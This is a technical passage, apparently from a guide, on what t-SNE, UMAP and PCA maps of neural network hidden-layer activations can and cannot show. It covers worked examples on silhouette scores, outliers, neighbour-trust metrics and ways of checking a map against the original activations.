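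PCA gives the right start for the circle because the circle is already flat, but it is less clear whether PCA is good enough for data that curl. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* attributes the success of another method, TriMap, at preserving global structure to its starting positions. In *ActUp* (2023), neither t-SNE nor UMAP unrolled a Swiss roll, a sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions, unless it started from Laplacian eigenmaps. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) gives examples in which UMAP preserved the large-scale arrangement from that start but not from PCA. But Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, saw no qualitative difference between the two starts on their data sets. These results are consistent if most real data sets have a large-scale arrangement that remains after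 flattening and the toy shapes do not. Nobody knows in advance which kind a given layer resembles, so it is worth making one map from each start. If the large-scale arrangement differs between the two maps, neither version is reliable.

*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, arguing that Laplacian eigenmaps are already close to the best solution of a simplified version of UMAP's objective and that the later steps only refine this solution locally.

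t-SNE needs starting positions very close to zero, which is why the recommended standard deviation is 0.0001. If they are too spread out, the optimisation often fails to reach a good map.

### Colouring the points

The last step is to colour each point by a label that played no part in placing the points, so that any agreement between colours and clusters is a finding. Colouring by class is common for hidden layers, as Coda and colleagues note, but the network learned from those classes even though t-SNE never used them. A label used in neither training nor t-SNE is more revealing. For example, if the points in each class also split by the hospital that took the X-ray, the layer probably carries information about the hospital, which the researcher may not have wanted.

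Researchers also colour maps by the output of a clustering algorithm. The algorithm should run on the original activations. If it runs on the map positions, the colours will match the islands automatically, so the match is not evidence that the activations form the same groups.

### PCA as an alternative

A researcher can also make a map with PCA alone, plotting the first principal component on one axis and the second on the other. Each axis is a direction in activation space, so the researcher can read off the weight of each unit or use activation maximisation to make an image for that axis. The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, and one can rotate or flip the map without changing what it shows. *Statistical embedding* (2021), a review of these methods from a statistician's viewpoint, likewise finds that t-SNE and UMAP lack PCA's strong interpretability.

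PCA also guarantees that two points are never further apart on the map than they are in the layer, because it only discards dimensions. A wide gap on a PCA map is therefore a real gap. Points that lie close together on the map may still be far apart in one of the discarded dimensions. This often happens when there are many classes, as it did with Coda and colleagues' ten clusters.

PCA takes seconds and suits questions about the overall layout of a layer, such as whether one direction separates two kinds of input. t-SNE is better for seeing which inputs are close neighbours when two directions cannot show this. Van der Maaten and Hinton checked how often a point's nearest neighbour showed a different digit in a set of 6,000 handwritten digits. This happened for 5.75 percent of points in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13 percent on a t-SNE map, so the map kept almost all of that information.

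### UMAP and how it differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, also starts from near neighbours and also pulls them together while pushing other points apart. It gives each pair a similarity v between 0 and 1 in the activation space and a similarity w on the map. Leaving out terms that the map cannot change, each pair adds the following amount to the cost, and UMAP lowers the total:

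$$-v \log w - (1 - v) \log(1 - w)$$

In the simplest version, which Böhm and colleagues use, w is $1/(1 + d^2)$ for two points a distance d apart on the map, as in t-SNE but without dividing by the total over all pairs. Two points 3 apart have a w of 0.1. They add 2.30 to the loss if they are neighbours (v = 1) and 0.11 if they are not (v = 0). At a distance of 1, either kind of pair adds 0.69.

Calculating the push between all pairs of points would be slow, so UMAP uses negative sampling. For each pull between neighbours, it pushes the point away from only five others, chosen at random. With 15 neighbours, that makes about 75 pushes per point in each round, whereas UMAP's full formula would require about 70,000 for a collection of 70,000 images.

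Böhm and colleagues used the MNIST digits to test which differences between t-SNE and UMAP matter. They replaced the similarities, first in t-SNE and then in UMAP, with a simpler version that gives each point's 15 nearest neighbours equal weight and all other points zero weight. Both maps barely changed. Simplifying UMAP's curve also had little effect. But multiplying the attraction in t-SNE by about 4 produced a map that looked like UMAP's, with smaller clusters and more white space. Their mathematical analysis traced this to UMAP's negative sampling, which weakens the repulsion far below what UMAP's formula specifies.

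van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Reviewer #2*, a conference poster, reached a compatible conclusion by a different route. They split each method into a relationship phase, which models how the inputs relate to one another, and a mapping phase, which places them on the page. This framework, set out in *When Dimensionality Reduction Meets Graph (Drawing) Theory* (2024), treats every input as a node in a graph and the map as a drawing of that graph. Their findings suggest that the main difference between the methods lies in UMAP's mapping phase and not in how it models the relationships. Negative sampling belongs to the mapping phase, so the two studies support each other. The poster describes its result as a suggestion, and the more detailed evidence is that of Böhm and colleagues.

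Clean, widely spaced clusters in a UMAP map are not evidence that UMAP found more structure than t-SNE, because the white space depends on the balance of attractive and repulsive forces. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for t-SNE, the strength of clusters in the data cannot always be inferred from the map. According to *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025), reading distances between clusters is a common misuse of both methods.

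The balance between attraction and repulsion affects which method suits a layer. Böhm and colleagues found that stronger repulsion shows separate clusters better and preserves more of each point's nearest neighbours, while stronger attraction shows continuous structure better. On the MNIST digits, ordinary t-SNE drew ten clusters with little space between them. Multiplying the attraction by 4 also brought out two groups of similar-looking digits, 4, 7 and 9 in one and 3, 5 and 8 in the other. Multiplying it by 30 joined all the clusters together. So t-SNE with no later exaggeration suits a layer that may sort its inputs into kinds. UMAP, or t-SNE with an exaggeration of about 4, is better for a layer that may represent something gradual, such as the angle of a rotating object. Kobak and Linderman report that FIt-SNE, a faster version of t-SNE, runs at least as quickly as UMAP for two-dimensional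 maps, so speed is no longer a reason to choose UMAP for them.

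## What can and cannot be read from a map

People usually want to draw one of five conclusions from a map of a layer: that the inputs fall into groups, that the groups are well separated, that one group is more varied than another, that two groups are close to each other, or that some input is an outlier. Some of these conclusions are safer than others, because t-SNE keeps near neighbours close together but changes almost everything else to fit the data on a flat page.

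Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested conclusions drawn from t-SNE maps on artificial data whose structure was known in advance. They drew points from simple distributions, made maps at perplexities from 2 to 100, and compared each map with the original arrangement.

### Islands as evidence of groups

If a layer sorts its inputs into groups that are far enough apart, t-SNE will show them as separate clusters. Arora and colleagues (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved this for t-SNE run with gradient descent, the usual method. The 2018 proof covers a wide family of single-peaked clusters, including those shaped like a bell curve.

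These proofs predict the map from the data. Someone reading a map needs to infer the reverse, that islands on the map imply groups in the layer, and this is not true in general. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, which contains no groups, yet at a perplexity of 2 the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. Every point has two nearest neighbours even in pure noise, and at that setting t-SNE mainly keeps each point close to those two, so it gathers the points into small clumps.

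At a perplexity of 30, the clumps were gone and the points were spread almost evenly over the map. This is a fair picture of the data, because points drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions lie close to the surface of a sphere, at roughly equal spacing. Clumps that appear only at very low perplexities are therefore weak evidence that the data contains groups. Mapping random data with the same number of rows and columns, using the same settings, helps show how much clumping noise alone produces.

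### Why a wide gap can come from a weak grouping

White space between two islands on a map cannot support the conclusion that the layer keeps the two groups far apart. Bergam and colleagues prove this in a few lines.

The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the data set's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, and a score of 0 means no separation.

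Suppose a layer has two clusters, and any two points are 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and 10 apart if they are not. The silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. With enough dimensions, it is always possible to add the same constant C to every squared distance. For C = 1,000, moving each point about 22.4 along a new axis of its own adds 500 + 500 to the squared distance between any two points.

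| Added to each squared distance | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.005 |

t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from all four data sets. It turns distances into neighbour probabilities, and the constant cancels out of them:

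$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

Because this holds for every bandwidth $\sigma_i$, the search for the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value as before. The earlier point had neighbours at squared distances 1, 1 and 16. Adding 1,000 to each makes them 1,001, 1,001 and 1,016. The third neighbour was four times as far away as the other two and is now less than 1 percent further away, but the probabilities are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0003.

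Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set with a silhouette score above zero, there is another with an arbitrarily small fraction of that score and exactly the same possible maps at every perplexity. They also built such a data set to match a real one of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. Reducing the number of dimensions with PCA first, as most researchers do, breaks the exact match, but in their tests data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

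The impostor dataset preserves the order of the distances. Each point has the same nearest neighbours, so the groups in the example still exist, but points in the other group are only 5 percent further away than points in the same group, instead of ten times as far. A gap on a map can therefore appear with any amount of separation in the layer. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) also found that t-SNE and similar methods can exaggerate the separation between clusters, and traced the effect to a discontinuity in how the methods place points.

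Ignoring the constant can also be useful. Suppose a layer has 2,000 units and each activation carries independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The noise adds about 2 × 2,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 to every squared distance, which is the shift in the third row of the table. t-SNE would still draw the two clusters clearly. Earlier work cited by Bergam and colleagues suggests that ignoring the constant helps to filter out noise in high dimensions. When they sampled two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly equal as the dimension grew, but the map hardly changed. A later layer could also ignore such noise by reading only the direction that separates the clusters. So a silhouette score of 0.05 doesn't show that the network confuses the two groups, any more than a wide gap on the map shows that they are far apart.

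Because of this cancellation, any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, such as one with five islands and one with a single blob, can also come from two nearly identical data sets, as Bergam and colleagues proved. Such a pair can be built by taking a data set behind each map, adding a huge constant to all its squared distances and shrinking the result. Both data sets then approach the same limit, in which all points are equally far apart. With 200 points and squared distances differing by no more than 1 percent, the researchers obtained very different maps. UMAP was just as unstable on these data sets.

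These pairs are constructed on purpose, and a small random change to a layer with strong clusters would not have this effect. But distances between points tend to become similar in spaces with many dimensions. When the distances between a layer's activations are similar, the map depends on small differences, and a second sample of inputs is a good test of whether those differences mean anything.

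### When a map hides groups

A map without islands is also weak evidence that there are no groups. In 2021, Yang and colleagues collected real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show faithfully, even with reasonable tuning. This does not contradict the 2018 proof, which requires more separation than these data sets have.

A single extra point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE map showed two clearly separate groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups were no longer visible in the t-SNE map, while a PCA map hardly changed.

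In 2,000 dimensions, most of the distance between two points comes from random variation. If each coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 (√4,000) apart, but each is only about 45 (√2,000) from the centre of the cluster. A point in the middle of the data can therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost all the others.

The perplexity setting explains the rest. Suppose a point's 399 original neighbours are almost equally far away and the perplexity is 30. Without the added point, the program must use a very narrow bandwidth to bring the effective number of neighbours down to 30, and this magnifies the small differences in distance between the point's own cluster and the other one. The added point can take about 55 percent of the probability by itself. With the remaining 45 percent spread thinly over the 399 others, the perplexity is already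 down to 30, so the bandwidth can stay wide and the differences between the clusters have little effect on the probabilities.

Bergam and colleagues constructed one data set with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42. They proved that, after adding one point to each, the two data sets have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at a perplexity of 1.

Another test used data much like the activations of a hidden layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to connect the topics could halve the map's silhouette score. A single added point did less damage in UMAP than in t-SNE, but several could still change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

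Inputs with average activations, such as blank images or nearly empty texts, might hide the groups in a map of a layer if they lie near the middle of the data. Removing them and redrawing the map is a useful check before concluding that the layer has no groups.

### Width and distance

A class that forms a wide island on a t-SNE map isn't necessarily more varied than one that forms a small island, because t-SNE evens out the sizes of clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues applied it to two clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two islands came out about the same size. The data were already two-dimensional, so lack of room on the page can't explain this.

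This happens because each point's bandwidth adapts to its surroundings. In the example with squared distances 1, 1 and 16, multiplying every distance by 10 changes the squared distances to 100, 100 and 1,600. Raising $2\sigma_i^2$ from 2 to 200 then gives the same probabilities as before. A t-SNE map could therefore show photographs of bananas and photographs of furniture as clusters of the same size, even if the network represents all the bananas almost identically and the furniture in many different ways.

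Distances between islands are somewhat more informative, but only under conditions that are hard to check from the map. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed the arrangement well, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. At 100 the distances were right, but one cluster looked much smaller than the others.

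With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tried recovered the arrangement of the clusters. Raising the perplexity to 200, the size of each cluster, recovers it. But a real layer may have groups of 30 inputs and groups of 3,000, and t-SNE uses one perplexity for the whole map.

t-SNE usually keeps no information about how far apart two distant clusters are. With a $2\sigma_i^2$ of 2, a neighbour at distance 10 has a numerator of $e^{-50}$ and one at distance 50 has a numerator of $e^{-1250}$. Both are effectively zero, so neither attracts the point. Where the two clusters end up then depends only on the starting positions and the repulsion between points. Starting from principal components therefore helps, but not enough to make the large distances trustworthy.

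A researcher should measure spread and distances in the original activations before claiming that one group is more varied than another or that two groups are close. densMAP, a variant of UMAP, also tries to preserve the density of clusters. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* recommends densMAP when both local and large-scale structure matter.

### Shapes

Curves, rings and long streaks in a map can reflect real shapes in the data. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on an elongated cloud of points in 50 dimensions, the map showed it as elongated if the perplexity was high enough. Two parallel lines of points also appeared as two lines, but bent slightly outwards, because t-SNE magnifies the crowded middle of each line more than its ends.

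t-SNE itself produces some of the shapes in a map. In one test, a tight cluster of 75 points sat inside a cloud of 75 points that was 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 30, the map showed the tight cluster surrounded by the other points but made it look far too large. At 50, the outer points formed a ring. Someone who saw a map like that of a hidden layer might conclude that the layer arranges those inputs in a circle, but the ring shows only that the outer points are all about the same distance from the inner cluster. Clusters pinched almost into lines or dots usually mean that the program stopped too early.

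Repeating a run can expose some of these problems. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions, five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture, apart from rotations and reflections. A feature that changes between runs is therefore unreliable, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a feature is real, because the ring in the previous example would probably also appear every time.

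### Outliers

t-SNE tends to draw outliers close to the other points, even though their activations are far from the rest, so they can be hard to spot on a map. They would be useful to find, because an outlier might be a corrupted file or a kind of input that the network was not trained on.

The averaging step that gives an outlier a definite place on the map also gives even the most remote input at least half the total attraction of a typical point. This attraction pulls the input towards the rest of the map until the forces balance.

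Bergam and colleagues derived a limit on how far a point can lie from the rest of a t-SNE map. They measured this as the gap between the point and the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). For large collections, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 in any finished map, whatever the data. In practice, they seldom saw a ratio above 0.2. An input that is 100 diameters away from the others in the layer might therefore appear just outside the nearest cluster, or even among the other points.

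They also compared t-SNE with PCA on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them together. In their tests, UMAP also hid distant outliers, and it placed them inside clusters more often than t-SNE did.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* gives the opposite advice, rating t-SNE and UMAP above PCA for finding outliers. Its main evidence is a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which the two methods worked best for this task. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an outlier. The paper's definition includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, and t-SNE may do this well for a point whose neighbours come from several groups, since it could place the point between them. Bergam and colleagues were concerned with points that are far from all others. For finding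 those, the proof and the mechanism behind it are more convincing than the user study, and a list of the inputs farthest from their nearest neighbours in the layer is more reliable than any map.

### How often people misread maps

These limits have been public since at least 2016, but researchers often ignore them. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park, Shin and Seo, last revised in July 2026) reviews 136 papers on visual analytics, the design of interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The review records what each paper's map was for and whether the method suited that purpose.

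| Purpose of the map | Better suited, according to Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Finding an input's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how separate labelled classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing how dense clusters are | PCA, MDS |

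Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is an older method designed to reproduce all the distances between points on the page. Most papers that used a map for one of the first three purposes chose a suitable method. The proportion was much lower for the last four, which include comparing distances between clusters. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. The pattern was similar among papers published after Wattenberg and colleagues' guide.

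The fifth row matters most for hidden layers. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge class separation in this way to explain how a trained model tells its classes apart. Someone who colours a t-SNE map of a layer by class and points to the gaps is doing the same.

Their figures measure how often people used an unsuitable method, not how often they reached a false conclusion. The researchers judged suitability from the method's name alone, because almost none of the papers reported settings such as perplexity. Someone who compared cluster distances on a t-SNE map with a large perplexity and a PCA start would count as misusing it, even if the distances on that map were right. PCA and MDS also had misuse rates of around 50 percent. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of papers in other fields, also found the opposite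 mistake. Many researchers used PCA to look for clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP do better. Some papers also labelled the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots or added grid lines, as if the coordinates had meaning.

To find out why people misuse the two methods, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps regularly. Three chose UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Five had followed recommendations from colleagues, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT. More than 40 percent of the papers in the review gave no reason for their choice of method.

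Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, with well-separated groups, and four of them did not understand what the settings did. The same problem arises when people tune feature visualisation until they like the pictures.

Jeon and colleagues also asked eight specialists in these methods why published warnings had not helped. Five said the reason was software, since t-SNE and UMAP have polished libraries and many alternatives are hard to find or run. Two suggested that people like pictures with clear clusters. Both samples are small, so the interviews are better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common they are.

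### Whether the maps are worth making

Defenders of t-SNE and UMAP usually describe them as tools for forming hypotheses. A researcher sees an island of points, asks what its inputs have in common, and then tests the answer by other means. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises testing insights from UMAP experimentally and never taking them at face value.

Chari and Pachter rejected even this limited role in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023). According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data, and gave systematic evidence that the maps are highly distorted and often misrepresent both neighbours and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that two-dimensional maps of single-cell data "do make sense", in the words of their paper's title.

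The two sides disagree less about large-scale structure than the titles of their papers suggest. Jeon and colleagues cite the reply among studies showing that t-SNE and UMAP represent cluster density and separation poorly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the maps show neighbours and groups correctly. If the maps do so often enough, they are useful for exploration despite their other faults; otherwise there is little reason to use them.

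General theory supports the critics. According to Bergam and colleagues, Snoeck and others proved in 2026 that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions, including PCA and t-SNE, must misrepresent the neighbours in almost all data sets. But a vast number of those data sets have no structure that anyone would want to see, and real data can be much easier to map, as van der Maaten and Hinton's handwritten digits were. A researcher can measure whether a particular layer is more like the digits or the difficult cases.

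The defence also depends on researchers testing their hypotheses, and on the map having a fair chance of suggesting the right ones. Checking a false island wastes some time, but missing a real group is likely to be worse, because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. Researchers who already have some reason to expect a group in a layer, such as a known difference between two sources of photographs, should test for it directly even if it does not appear on the map.

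## Checking a map against the original activations

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, made t-SNE maps of networks trained to read house numbers in SVHN, a collection of street photographs. On the map of a convolutional network's last hidden layer, each digit formed two clusters. The images showed that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds.

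Such a pattern is a claim about the layer, so a researcher can test it without relying on the map:

1. State the pattern as a property of the inputs, such as "dark digit or light digit", so that anyone can sort new inputs without looking at the map.
2. Redraw the map from other starting positions, at other perplexities and with other inputs.
3. Measure how many of each point's neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the layer.
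4. Look for the groups in the original activations and measure how far apart they are.
5. Train a simple classifier to predict the property from the full activations, and test it on new inputs.

### Redrawing the map

Changing the perplexity alters the neighbour probabilities that t-SNE tries to match, before any point moves, as Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *LambdaLens*. A new seed can also change the map, but it leaves those probabilities the same. It is best to vary one at a time, using the same starting positions for every perplexity.

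Two maps can also differ only by a rotation or a reflection. Procrustes alignment removes this difference by centring both maps, then rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the typical distance between a point's two positions, divided by the typical distance from the centre of the map. Using random starts and a version of t-SNE for graphs, Wang and colleagues saw variation of roughly 17 to 27 percent between seeds. If the runs had not shared a start, a change of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the setting.

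t-SNE maps that start from principal components look much the same whatever the seed, because they all start from the same layout. Their agreement is weak evidence that a pattern is present in the original activations, so comparing maps requires random starts or a fresh sample of inputs.

A map can be misleading even when different random starts agree. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 data sets. For one set of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. For a single bell-shaped cloud, the runs were almost identical, and all showed the same false patches of high and low density because UMAP was reproducing accidental clumps in that sample.

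The paper's remedy is to add noise to the data or leave out some inputs before each run, then align the maps and give each point its median position. The median works better than the mean when a point lands on the left in 60 runs and on the right in 40, because the mean would put it in the middle, where it never landed. Adding 1 or 5 percent noise reduced the false patches without much effect on the usual quality scores. More noise damaged local neighbourhoods but improved several measures of the larger layout. The median map can also show uncertainty, for example with each point coloured by how far it moves between runs. Nobody has yet tested which of these displays helps readers most.

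### Counting the neighbours that survive

Suppose a map places the cat, fox, car and teapot from the earlier table along a line, together with the cat in better light, whose activations were (8, 0, 0). The fox is at 0, the cat at 1, the car at 2.5, the teapot at 6 and the brighter cat at 7. The map seems to show two groups, with the fox, cat and car in one and the teapot and brighter cat in the other.

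| Photograph | Nearest in the layer | Nearest on the map | Layer rank of the map's choice | Map rank of the layer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | cat | cat | 1 | 1 |
| cat | fox | fox | 1 | 1 |
| car | cat | cat | 1 | 1 |
| teapot | car | brighter cat | 4 | 2 |
| brighter cat | cat | teapot | 4 | 3 |

The k-nearest-neighbour recall is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the layer that are still among its k nearest on the map. With k = 1, three of the five points keep the same nearest neighbour, so the recall is 0.6.

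Recall treats a near miss and a gross error alike, whereas trustworthiness takes account of how wrong each false neighbour is:

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \left( r(i,j) - k \right)$$

In this formula, n is the number of points, $U_k(i)$ is the set of points among i's k nearest on the map but not in the layer, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the layer. For five points and k = 1, the fraction in front is 1/15. The two false neighbours both have rank 4, so each adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the sum, and the trustworthiness is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6.

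Continuity swaps the roles of the map and the layer, so it penalises true neighbours that the map has moved apart. The teapot's true neighbour ranks second in the map and the brighter cat's ranks third, so continuity is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The false group is the map's worse fault, since the teapot and the brighter cat are further apart in the layer than any other pair. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) argues that trustworthiness matters more than continuity for someone interpreting a map, especially in small neighbourhoods.

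*Channel Charting* (2018) also defines trustworthiness for each point, and the overall score is the average of these values. The teapot and the brighter cat score 0, and the other three points score 1. Colouring a map by these values shows which parts to distrust.

The researcher should use the full activations to find each input's nearest neighbours in the layer, even if t-SNE worked from 50 principal components. Otherwise the score doesn't reflect whatever PCA discarded.

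### What a good neighbour score leaves out

A poor map can have excellent trustworthiness. Suppose that in a map of 10,000 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of every point are all wrong, but in the layer these false neighbours rank about 100th on average. The recall is 0 and the trustworthiness is about 0.99. Even a map with its points scattered at random would have a trustworthiness of about 0.5. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, similarly consider the usual scores helpful for comparing maps but hardly useful for judging one map alone. Recall is also worth reporting, at two or three values of k, along with the same scores for a PCA map.

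High recall doesn't show that the gaps between islands are real either. Recall, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the distances, so they would be the same for all four data sets in the earlier table, even though the silhouette scores fell from 0.90 to 0.005. The clumps that t-SNE draws from pure noise can also score well, because they contain real near neighbours.

### Looking for the groups in the layer

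A researcher can check an island by running a clustering algorithm on the original activations and seeing whether it finds the same group. The silhouette score should also be computed on the original activations. Noise alone can lower the score, so it is useful to compare it with the score after randomly shuffling the points among groups of the same sizes.

Clustering the output of UMAP can give a very different answer. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted bits from radio signals. The researchers fed DeepRx 40,000 simulated transmissions with known physical conditions, such as the signal-to-noise ratio and the speed of the user's device. They then looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and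 leaves other points unassigned.

In one layer, their method put 33,063 of the transmissions into a single cluster, and none of the other seven had more than 14. A standard measure of cluster quality was only 0.01. A two-dimensional UMAP map of the same layer showed continuous paths ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, which is plausible because a receiver has to adapt gradually as a signal gets weaker.

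Tuononen and colleagues clustered the activations of a layer near the output without UMAP and found 139 clusters, of which the interpretable ones lay at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. When they reduced the activations to five dimensions with UMAP before clustering, the same algorithm found 1,176 clusters. These included about 24,000 transmissions instead of 19,000, but had no clear physical meaning. They suspect that UMAP split a continuous structure into pieces.

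The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The clusters might reflect something the researchers didn't check, such as the number of reference symbols, which varied between transmissions and is missing from their printed cluster summaries. Measuring how well the 1,176 groups separate in the original activations would be a more direct test. The case is still a good reason not to assume that UMAP is harmless as a first step before clustering, even in five dimensions, which give it more room than two.

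### Training a classifier on the activations

Clustering groups activations by distance, so it can miss a property that the layer represents along a single direction with little effect on those distances. A linear classifier, which learns one weight per unit, can find such a direction.

The classifier must be tested on inputs that it did not train on. In a layer with 1,000 units, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups of inputs if there are no more than 1,001 inputs in total, even if the groups were assigned at random. The new inputs also need labels, which is why the procedure begins by restating the pattern as a property of the inputs. Anyone can see whether the digit in a new photograph is dark or light, whereas assigning the photograph to an island would require redrawing the map.

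To check the SVHN pattern, a researcher would label some new images as dark or light, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. Repeating this with the raw pixels and with an untrained network would show whether training had made the property easier to read.

Rauber and colleagues tested their finding differently, by retraining the networks on images filtered to keep only the edges, which makes dark and light digits look alike. The new maps no longer had two islands per digit. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for a fully connected network and by 0.65 points for the convolutional one. This is good evidence that the map had revealed a real source of difficulty, although the filter also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, which may account for part of the gain.

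Tuononen and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical conditions from DeepRx's activations. For delay spread, a measure of how much echoes smear the signal, the error fell on the training data but not on new data, and the predictions stayed near the average. Their maps showed no pattern for delay spread either. In a layer called B3-POST, slower devices seemed to gather near the centre of the map, though the researchers call this a noisy visual impression. The small networks also failed to predict speed, but they used activations from two other layers, so the impression remains unconfirmed.

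### Why class labels are a poor stand-in for clusters

Many researchers judge a map by whether points of the same class lie together. Rauber and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its class. They mapped 2,000 test images each from SVHN, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) with t-SNE's default settings. The fully connected network had four hidden layers of 1,000 units.

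| Data | Network | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit (%) | Network's test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | raw pixels | 89.1 | – |
| MNIST | fully connected, untrained | last hidden layer | 83.8 | – |
| MNIST | fully connected, trained | last hidden layer | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | fully connected, untrained | last hidden layer | 20.9 | – |
| SVHN | fully connected, trained | first hidden layer | 52.8 | 77.4 |
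| SVHN | fully connected, trained | last hidden layer | 67.0 | 77.4 |
| SVHN | convolutional, trained | last hidden layer | 85.0 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, trained | last hidden layer | 53.4 | 79.2 |

Training improved the score in both cases where the table allows a comparison. But the untrained network already scored 83.8 percent on MNIST, because the digits are fairly distinct as raw pixels and random weights preserve much of that difference. So a tidy map of a trained layer is not enough to show that the network learned to separate the classes.

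The CIFAR-10 row shows the opposite problem. Only about half of a point's neighbours shared its class, but the network's output layer, a linear classifier applied to the same activations, got 79 percent of the test images right. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a point with four matching neighbours out of six counts as 67 percent in the hit score but as fully correct in a majority vote. Still, a map that mixes classes together is weak evidence that the layer has failed to separate them.

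Labels also mislead when a class contains more than one group. A score that rewards one cluster per digit would mark down the SVHN map for separating dark digits from light ones. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a data set in which the class "abnormal" forms two dense regions, and concludes that its labels cannot fairly be used to judge a clustering. Two newer scores, label-trustworthiness and label-continuity, avoid the problem by measuring whether the map has created class structure that the original data lacked or destroyed structure that it had. Wang and colleagues use these scores because they let a class occupy several clusters.

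When most of a point's neighbours belong to another class, the point's label is sometimes wrong, but *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that the mismatch alone cannot show which class is correct. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the SVHN training images on Rauber and colleagues' map, and one of those was mislabelled.

### Finding out where a fault comes from

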